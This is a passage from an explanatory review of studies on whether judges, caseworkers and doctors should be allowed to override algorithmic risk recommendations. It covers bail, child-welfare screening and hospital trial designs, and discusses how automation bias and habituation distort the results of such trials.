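Angelova and colleagues think the better judges make better use of private information. Both groups of judges gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used. To check how far those facts explained the results, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from them and estimated how much misconduct the predicted decisions would have led to. The two models did about equally well, so the recorded facts don't explain the gap between the groups. The better judges did better than their model, and the other judges did worse than theirs. The researchers had formed the groups according to the judges' actual results, so this last contrast was nearly guaranteed and adds little evidence.

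Release conditions may also explain part of the gap. The better judges were about 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision, nine points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions, and seven points more likely to ban contact with a victim. If these conditions reduce misconduct, a judge can beat the algorithm without being better at choosing whom to release. The court would still benefit from that judge's discretion, but it could get the same benefit by automating the release decision and having a human set the conditions.

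The weaker judges also seemed to react to irrelevant events. After they heard a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate rose by 0.2 points. Each figure has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups is suggestive but could be due to chance. For judges as a whole, the rate fell by 5.4 points, which is much more than chance would explain.

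In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. A court could teach weaker judges to consider the last three factors, but nobody has yet shown that this would make them better judges.

### Were the judges trying to do something else?

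A judge who looks bad at preventing misconduct may have been pursuing another aim. Some judges may care about violent crime but little about missed court dates. Others may want to narrow racial gaps, or hesitate to jail people who would lose their jobs.

Angelova and colleagues first reply that the law allows bail judges in this city to consider only the risk of misconduct. But judges may have aims that the law doesn't permit, so the researchers also reran the analysis with other measures. Counting only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crime gave similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About a third of the judges treated white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike than the algorithm did. These tended to be the more accurate judges, so the less accurate ones were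 not giving up accuracy for fairness.

They also compared judges with the algorithm separately by defendants' race, age, education and seriousness of charge. This is a good test for favouritism because the judge and the algorithm have the same release rate within each group. If a judge deliberately releases more young defendants, that leniency alone doesn't count as an error. In every subgroup, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

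The test cannot rule out that judges have aims that depend on facts missing from the data. If a judge releases a single mother instead of a slightly safer man with no children, the comparison counts this as a bad prediction, even if the judge predicted both risks perfectly. Angelova and colleagues accept that in such a case they could say only that the judge fell short of the legal mandate, not why.

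Judges respond to pressures other than risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, while misconduct by defendants barely changed. If a judge's overrides depend on the electoral calendar, some of them reflect the judge's concern about being blamed.

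The 90% also doesn't measure how many judges misread risk, because a judge could weigh every recorded fact as well as a person can without a computer and still do worse than the algorithm. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports the economist Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This doesn't contradict the 90%, because it is a minimum for a different failing in a different city.

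### Why did the judge do better in Dane County?

In Dane County, the algorithm alone made more needless decisions to set cash bail than the judge did, and it was not significantly better however the two kinds of mistake were weighted. In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm outperformed nine out of ten judges. The results differ partly because Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the Dane County tool's original recommendations, while Angelova and colleagues evaluated a retuned version of the mid-Atlantic city's algorithm.

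Both findings can be true of the same defendants. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct if released, and the algorithm recommends detaining many more people than the judge does.

| | Detained | Misconduct among those released | Needless detentions | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 130 of 750 (17.3%) | 180 | 310 |
| Original recommendations | 360 | 95 of 640 (14.8%) | 255 | 350 |
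| Algorithm retuned to the judge's release rate | 250 | 120 of 750 (16%) | 170 | 290 |

The judge makes 40 fewer mistakes than the original recommendations but 20 more than the retuned algorithm. The algorithm ranks defendants better than the judge does, but its designers set the cut-off too strictly for anyone who thinks the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. A county in this position should keep the judge rather than enforce the recommendations as they stand, and might do better still by moving the cut-off.

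Like the tool in this table, Dane County's tool was harsher than the judge. It is unknown whether it also ranked people better than the judge did.

In the mid-Atlantic city, retuning made much less difference on average. The algorithm recommended releasing about 84% of defendants and the judges released 83%, so we can also make a rough comparison with the original recommendations. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the defendants the algorithm recommended for release would have had a misconduct rate of 13.8%. Together with their other averages, this implies the following for every 1,000 defendants.

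| | Judges | Original recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 830 | 840 |
| Misconduct after release | 132 | 116 |
| Detained needlessly | 155 | 129 |

By this calculation, the judges' right to override added about 16 cases of misconduct per 1,000 defendants. Dividing by the override rate of 18% gives roughly nine more cases for every 100 overrides. The error in the 13.8% figure alone means the increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 29 per 1,000 defendants.

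The choice of loss cannot explain the conflict by itself. Angelova and colleagues counted only misconduct, whereas the Dane County analysis also counted needless cash bail. But on these estimates, the original recommendations in the city led to fewer mistakes of both kinds than the judges' decisions did, so the judges would also have done worse under the Dane County measure, whatever weight it gave to needless detention.

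The remaining differences between the two studies are in the tools and the judges. The city had built its algorithm for its own defendants, tested it on them and updated it several times, and its scores predicted misconduct well. Dane County used a tool that many other places share, and it separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly there. The Dane County decisions also came from a single judge, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). If one judge in ten can beat a good algorithm, finding one who can beat a mediocre algorithm would not be very surprising. Neither study supports a general claim that judges are better or worse than algorithms.

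### A glitch that displayed the wrong scores

The second kind of natural experiment varies what the human sees. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the previously mentioned fault in Allegheny County's tool for screening calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. The tool gives each call a risk score from 1 to 20, and a worker decides whether to send an investigator. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the screen marks the call as a mandatory investigation, which the worker can decline only with a supervisor's approval.

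After the launch in August 2016, some database queries, such as those for a family's past contacts with public services, wrongly returned zeros. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers later calculated what each score should have been and analysed 11,802 calls.

Comparing calls with the same displayed score but different correct scores shows whether workers notice errors. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent investigators in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and in about 30% of the others. Comparing calls with the same correct score but different displayed scores shows how much the displayed score influences them. Among calls that the screen should have marked as mandatory, workers sent investigators at about the same rate whether the displayed score was high or low.

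Workers were worse at resisting false alarms. They investigated 57% of the calls that the screen marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all the calls it marked as mandatory. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and 34% of mandatory labels overall.

The investigation results suggest that the workers were right to distrust the low scores. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services in more than half of those with understated scores and in 15% of the rest. These figures cover only investigated calls, and nobody knows what an investigator would have found after the calls that workers declined. Whether to offer services is also another official's decision, which may differ from what was best for the child.

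A query that wrongly returns zero causes the largest error where the true number is large, so the fault understated scores for families with long records rather than for a random set of families. The workers could still see those records in a separate system, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. Their success may therefore have depended less on private information than on access to the correct inputs. Staff who had only the score, or who had never worked without it, might have missed the same errors.

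Even so, the episode reveals a benefit of overrides that a study of a working algorithm can't detect. Suppose that doctors' overrides cause one extra complication per 100 patients in a normal week, but prevent nine per 100 in a week when the program malfunctions. Overrides then prevent more complications than they cause if the program malfunctions more than one week in ten. A trial run only in normal weeks would measure only the harm, so its results would favor abolishing the right to override.

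### When the recommendation changes and the prediction doesn't

An override can reflect a different aim as well as a different view of the risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky law to separate the prediction from the recommendation.

Kentucky's bail judges already had access to a risk level of low, moderate or high for each defendant. From June 2011, the state also recommended bail without a money payment for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and it calculated the levels as before. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk" over the telephone. If judges care about recommendations only for the information in them, this one should not have affected their decisions, because anyone who knew the risk level could work out the recommendation.

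Using about 131,000 cases, Albright compared the change in bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk ones. Decisions not to require money bail rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The same law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored, and this might explain part of the increase.

To measure that part, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation stays the same. Albright used the jumps in judges' decisions there before and after the law to estimate that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. The 30–40% effect in marginal cases reported earlier is what remains after allowing for the other 20%. As a further check, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whose low risk was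 obvious without a tool. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

Albright's explanation is that recommendations reduce judges' liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the state's advice can point to it, while a judge who overrode advice to detain has no such defense. The data fit this explanation better than the idea that judges were merely learning about risk, but they don't rule out others. Judges may have seen the law as a statement of what the public wanted, or taken the easiest option in a short telephone call.

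These estimates concern bail decisions, not misconduct, so they don't show whether the judges were right to demand money. They do make override rates harder to interpret. Only 32% of cases received lenient bail before the change, while the new recommendation covered about 90%. Even after lenient bail rose by 50%, judges were still overriding the recommendation in about half the cases it covered. If the state had set a stricter cut-off on the same scores, many of those decisions would have counted as compliance, even though the judges' view of each defendant's risk would have been the same.

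## When can a randomised trial of overrides still mislead?

Randomisation makes the cases in each arm alike, but it doesn't stop people from applying what they learn in one arm to the other. Suppose a hospital shows its doctors a program's discharge recommendations for a random half of their patients. After a few weeks, a doctor may notice that the program recommends discharge whenever the blood tests are normal, and start applying that rule to patients whose recommendations are hidden. The trial then no longer compares decisions made with the program to decisions made without it, because the program has influenced both.

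A trial of the right to override is less exposed to this problem, because in the locked arm the hospital carries out the recommendation whatever habits the doctor has formed. The open arm is still vulnerable, because a doctor who is allowed to override for only half of all patients gets less practice at it and may override differently from a doctor who always has the right.

### How earlier cases change later ones

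Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who has a default decision for each case. If the recommendation differs from the default, the judge switches to it with some probability, called responsiveness, and otherwise overrides it. Earlier research mostly treated responsiveness as a fixed trait of the judge. Raji and Liu let it depend on what the judge has seen so far, in three alternative models:

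- Treatment exposure: responsiveness rises with the share of past cases in which the judge saw a recommendation. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees the score only now and then may ignore it.
- Capacity constraint: responsiveness falls as the judge sees more high-risk predictions, because people can act on only so many warnings.
- Low trust: responsiveness falls as the judge sees more mistaken predictions. This requires the judge to find out about the mistakes, which is often impossible after a detention.

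In the simplest exposure model, a judge's responsiveness to recommendations is b + a × (share of past cases with a recommendation). Let ρ be the algorithm's detention rate minus the judges' default rate. If a trial shows the recommendation in a random half of each judge's cases, the estimated increase in the detention rate is ρ(b + a/2). If it shows one judge every recommendation and an otherwise identical judge none, the estimate is ρ(b + a), which is also the effect of adopting the algorithm everywhere. The case-by-case trial therefore underestimates that effect by aρ/2.

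Suppose judges alone would detain 25% of defendants and the algorithm 35%, with b = 0.2 and a = 0.4. The case-by-case trial would show detention rising by four percentage points, but full adoption would raise it by six. The trial also overstates how often judges will override the algorithm, because during the trial they reject 60% of the recommendations they initially disagree with, but after adoption they reject only 40%.

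Under the capacity model, the case-by-case estimate is instead too large by aργ/2, where γ is the share of high-risk predictions. An analyst who suspects that cases affect one another therefore can't correct the estimate without knowing which habit causes this.

Raji and Liu also reassigned the Dane County cases to simulated judges who behaved as in the exposure model. Varying how the recommendations were spread across judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulation shows how large the distortion could be, but not whether real judges behave this way.

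An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial found no effect of one case on the next. But its test compared different orderings of the cases while holding constant the share of cases with a printout. Raji and Liu point out that such a test can't detect a judge's reaction to the share itself. To detect it, a court could randomly assign judges to see the recommendation in a quarter, half or all of their cases. If the effect per case differs between these groups, judges' earlier cases affect their later decisions.

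Cases can also affect each other when caseworkers have limited time. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 caseworkers at employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. Each saw an algorithm's prediction of how long unemployment would last for a random half of their clients, 3,183 people in all. The offices hoped that caseworkers would give more help to people with long predicted spells. Instead, caseworkers became more likely to schedule an early second meeting with people with short predicted spells, and these people left unemployment faster. Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers wanted to avoid blame for failing with an easy case.

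The algorithm made no recommendations, so there was nothing to override, but a trial of overrides with the same design could overstate the benefit if staff moved time from one group to the other. Suppose an hour of help shortens unemployment by a day, and caseworkers had taken an hour from each client without a visible prediction and given it to a client with one. Clients with visible predictions would have left unemployment a day earlier and the others a day later, so the trial would have reported a gain of two days. If caseworkers had seen predictions for every client and had no additional hours, the average gain would have been zero.

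An organisation can avoid spillover between cases by randomising people, and keep case-by-case assignment for changes that are less likely to spill over. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, did both at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. They randomly chose which analysts received case lists from an algorithm instead of a manager, and separately which cases carried a suggested completion date. Assignment by algorithm lowered timely completion by five percentage points, and the suggested dates raised it by about four. The gain from the dates could still include some spillover if analysts finished dated cases on time by postponing undated ones.

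### What repeated use does to decisions

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, at least some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (19%) examined whether its effect changed with use or lingered after people lost access to it. That count is approximate, because an AI tool extracted the data and one researcher checked them, correcting 36 entries on this point. Of the 274 trials, 52 used case-by-case assignment and another 65 gave each person periods with and without the algorithm. Both designs let habits carry over between the two conditions.

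Wang and Baiocchi measure adaptation by comparing people with different histories on the same date. Here is an invented example for a ward that has used the discharge program for six months.

| What doctors saw until today | What they see today | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | No recommendation | 20% |
| No recommendations | A recommendation | 15% |
| Every recommendation | A recommendation | 17% |
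| Every recommendation | No recommendation | 23% |

The global effect is the difference between doctors who have always had the program and doctors who have never had it, 17 − 20 = −3 percentage points, an improvement. The immediate effect is the program's effect on doctors who see it for the first time, 15 − 20 = −5 points. The habituation effect is the effect of past use on doctors who have the program today, 17 − 15 = +2 points. The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect.

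The skilling effect compares doctors who have just lost the program with doctors who never had it. Here it is 23 − 20 = +3 points, which means doctors have become worse at deciding alone. A hospital needs this number to plan for days when the program is down.

Suppose the hospital had randomised by patient, and that half as much exposure causes half as much change. Doctors would make wrong decisions for 16% of patients with a visible recommendation and 21.5% of those without one. The trial would show an improvement of 5.5 percentage points, nearly twice the true global effect, mainly because the program had made decisions in the control arm worse.

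A benefit that fades, as in this example, could mean that doctors have begun to accept every recommendation or to ignore them all. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing the doctors to find out which. The override rate also helps, since it should fall if doctors are accepting every recommendation and rise if they are ignoring them. If the program does harm at first and helps later, the hospital should let doctors practise with it on old cases before they use it for real patients.

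### Three habits that distort a case-by-case trial

Wang and Baiocchi calculate the error for three simple patterns in which people change how they respond to recommendations, but decide the same way as before when they don't see one. In an invented example that fits their equations, the program is right about 80% of patients. Doctors deciding alone choose the action it would have recommended for 60% of patients, and this rises to 70% the first time they see a recommendation.

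With growing automation bias, doctors who see every recommendation eventually agree with 90% of them, right or wrong. With alert fatigue, each mistake they see makes them less willing to agree, and agreement settles at 66%. With gradual calibration, they learn to tell good recommendations from bad, and eventually accept 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. In a trial that shows doctors half the recommendations, their behaviour changes only half as much.

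| Habit | Mistakes avoided per 100 decisions: in the trial | After full adoption | Override rate: in the trial | After full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | 12 | 18 | 20% | 10% |
| Alert fatigue | 4.8 | 3.6 | 32% | 34% |
| Gradual calibration | 16 | 26 | 24% | 18% |

On first use, the program prevents six mistakes per 100 decisions in all three patterns. Automation bias then increases the benefit, because agreeing more often with a program that is right 80% of the time helps these doctors even when they agree blindly.

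The trial would also give the wrong answer about overrides if doctors learned when to trust the program as they got to know it. During the trial, they would override 240 of every 1,000 recommendations and be right in 80 of those cases, or a third. After full adoption, they would override 180 and be right in 100, or 56%. A hospital that relied on the trial would stop doctors from overriding the program, although they would have done better than the program once they knew it well.

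For a long trial, let p be the share of cases with a visible recommendation, c the share of recommendations that are right, and h the strength of the habit, which is 0.2 in all three examples. The errors in the estimated benefit are then:

- growing automation bias: too small by (1 − p)(2c − 1)h
- alert fatigue: too large by (1 − p)(2c − 1)(1 − c)h
- gradual calibration: too small by (1 − p)h.

The first two formulas assume that the program is right more than half the time. The alert-fatigue error is largest when the program is right 75% of the time, because a more accurate program annoys doctors less and a less accurate one provides less benefit to lose.

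All three errors shrink as p, the share of patients whose doctors see the recommendation, rises. Raising p from 50% to 90% would remove four fifths of the error. It would also leave fewer patients in the control arm, making the standard error about two thirds larger if outcomes vary equally in both arms. Raising p works only if seeing recommendations doesn't change doctors' other decisions. If it erodes their skill, showing more recommendations will worsen care in the control arm.

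### Staggering when people start and stop

Randomising by doctor removes the contamination, as long as doctors don't influence one another. If they discuss the program or compete for the same beds, the hospital has to randomise whole wards or sites. A trial in which some doctors always have the program and others never do will measure the global effect, but not how much of it is immediate.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" to measure all four effects. Some doctors always see the recommendations and some never do. Others start seeing them on randomly assigned dates, and the rest see them from the beginning but stop on randomly assigned dates. On any date, comparing doctors who have just started with those who have not yet seen a recommendation measures the immediate effect, and comparing doctors who have just stopped with that same group measures the skilling effect.

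With T periods, the design needs 2T groups. Wang and Baiocchi derive group sizes that minimise the worst-case combined error of the four estimates. For 100 doctors and five periods, their formula puts about 15 doctors in the group that never sees recommendations and 12 in the group that always does. In the last period, only these 27 doctors provide evidence on the global effect, so its standard error is almost twice what it would be had the hospital split all 100 doctors between the two groups.

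A case-by-case trial sometimes has a smaller overall error than the double wedge, even though its estimate is contaminated. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, the double wedge had the smaller error only with more than about 833 decision-makers when h was 0.1, or 175 when h was 0.2. For alert fatigue with h at 0.2, it needed more than 5,800 decision-makers. The median trial in their review had 89. However, these comparisons cover only the average global effect, and a case-by-case trial can't separate the other three effects without further assumptions about how people adapt.

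A small hospital could use the two-period version. For several months, half the doctors see every recommendation and half see none. For the last week, a random half of each group swaps. This creates four groups, whose results from that week form the four rows of the ward table above. The same plan works for the right to override, with some doctors gaining the right in the last week and others losing it.

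### When learning breaks monotonicity

Wang and Baiocchi also define effects for only the "yielding" decisions, where seeing the recommendation changes the person's choice to match it. The average effect in these cases is the change in outcomes divided by the rise in agreement. They define one version for people who have used the algorithm all along and another for first-time users. Comparing the two shows whether people have started yielding more often or in different cases. People follow the recommendation in every yielding decision, so neither version measures the effect of overrides.

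The division requires monotonicity, which means that seeing a recommendation must never turn someone against the recommended action. When people use the system repeatedly, this must hold whatever they have seen before. A doctor tired of false alarms would violate it by rejecting a sound recommendation to keep a patient they would have kept without the recommendation.

Doctors with good judgment can violate it too. With 1,000 patients and fully calibrated doctors, agreement rises from 480 to 720 of the 800 right recommendations and falls from 120 to 100 of the 200 wrong ones. The doctors avoid 260 mistakes, but agreement rises by only 220, so the formula gives 1.18 mistakes avoided per changed decision, which is impossible. The program alerted doctors to 20 errors they would have made, and the formula subtracts those cases from the number of changed decisions.

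An impossible ratio shows that the condition has been violated, but a smaller violation would give a plausible wrong answer. A hospital could check for violations by having doctors record a decision before and after they see the recommendation. Any doctor who switches away from the recommended action after seeing it has violated the condition. Committing to an early decision may change the final one, so the hospital should run this check on a separate random sample of patients.

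### People who can't override may stop looking

A worker who loses the right to override may also put less effort into the rest of the job. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, explain why with a model in which a human works to find out which option is best, while an AI finds the organisation's favourite option with probability r. The human values that option at v, between 0 and 1, and his or her own favourite at 1. The human keeps working until the cost of a little more effort equals

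1 − rv if the human has the final say, and
1 − r if the AI has it.

A human who lacks the final say benefits from effort only when the AI finds nothing. If the human has the final say, effort is also useful when the AI succeeds, because the human can choose their own favourite instead. If r = 0.6, v = 0.5 and the cost of effort e is e²/2, the human finds the answer 70% of the time with the final say and 40% without it. Someone who wants exactly what the organisation wants (v = 1) works equally hard with or without the final say.

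Real people may react more strongly than the model predicts. In a laboratory game in *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013), many subordinates without authority made less effort than would have paid them best.

Effort can also rise when a machine takes over part of a job. Gong and Png (2024), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, argue that automation lets workers concentrate on the tasks that remain. Png (2021) describes a field experiment in which supermarket cashiers scanned goods 10% faster at checkouts where they no longer collected payment. A locked program might free doctors' time in the same way. But the cashiers still had to scan the goods, whereas doctors may examine patients closely mainly to decide whether to override, and a locked program removes that decision.

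Suppose the locked doctors in the earlier hospital trial become less attentive, which causes five more complications among the 800 patients per 1,000 whom they would have discharged anyway. The locked arm's complication rate rises from 19% to 19.5%, and the difference between the arms grows from −2.25 to −2.75 points. Dividing by the 20% override rate then gives −13.75 points per override instead of −11.25. The difference between the arms is still correct, but the effect per override is wrong, as with the telephone calls described earlier.

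Recording blocked requests separates the effect of attention from the effect of overrides. If doctors in both arms record which patients they want to keep in hospital, the hospital can compare the patients nobody asked to keep. These patients go home in both arms, so any difference beyond chance must come from something other than overrides. In this example, complications would occur in 130 of 800 such patients in the locked arm and 125 of 800 in the open arm. Doctors may stop recording requests they know will be refused, so the hospital should grant a small random share of them.

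A trial that blocks overrides for individual patients may completely miss the loss of effort that comes from taking away doctors' discretion, because its doctors still need to stay alert for the patients whose recommendations they can override. Blocking all overrides by some doctors is a better test, but it may still understate the loss. *(De)motivational effects of feeling (dis)trusted* (Abraham and Krcal, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which workers made less effort when a manager deliberately gave them less responsibility than when a random device did. Doctors might similarly tolerate losing overrides by lottery in a trial but resent a deliberate decision to remove them permanently. However, the experiment singled out one of two workers, and a block that applies to every doctor may feel less insulting.

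Effort may also depend on the algorithm's quality. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters given a low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved, an effect driven by the more experienced recruiters. A trial's result may therefore stop applying once the organisation upgrades its algorithm, even if the staff and the override rules stay the same.

### Average overrides and additional ones

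An accurate estimate of the average effect of past overrides may not predict what happens if an organisation permits more of them, because people choose which recommendations to override. The ones they accepted probably differ from the ones they overrode.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives one reason a trial can mislead. In its model, a person works on a problem alone only if the expected gain in accuracy over the AI's answer justifies the effort, and so may accept that answer even when their own would be slightly more reliable. Suppose a correct decision is worth an hour of a doctor's time and working through a case takes six minutes. The doctor will work through a case only if doing so raises the chance of a correct decision by at least ten percentage points. If a better screen cuts the work to three minutes, the doctor will also take on cases where the gain is between five and ten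 points. The gain in these additional cases is smaller than in any of the earlier ones, so the average gain measured with the old screen would overstate the benefit of the new one.

In this model, additional effort still helps because people know how accurate they are. An overconfident doctor could start overriding the program in cases where it performs better, and these additional overrides would do harm even if past overrides had helped on average.

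Zhao and colleagues' figures from the vending trial imply that unlimited overrides reduced sales by about 0.6% for each 1% reduction in stock. If overrides within the two-cut limit did not reduce sales, each further 1% reduction in stock beyond that limit lowered sales by about 1.8%. A manager deciding whether to relax the limit needs the 1.8% figure.

To measure the effect of changing an override limit, an organisation has to randomise the limit and compare neighbouring levels, as in the hospital trial with a locked arm, a form arm and a free arm. If the ratio's assumptions are doubtful, the company can still compare total sales and stock under each limit. Comparing Zhao and colleagues' three rules can't show whether a limit of one or four would do better than two. A trial with limits of one, two, four and eight could, but its results would be less precise because each group would have fewer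 workers.
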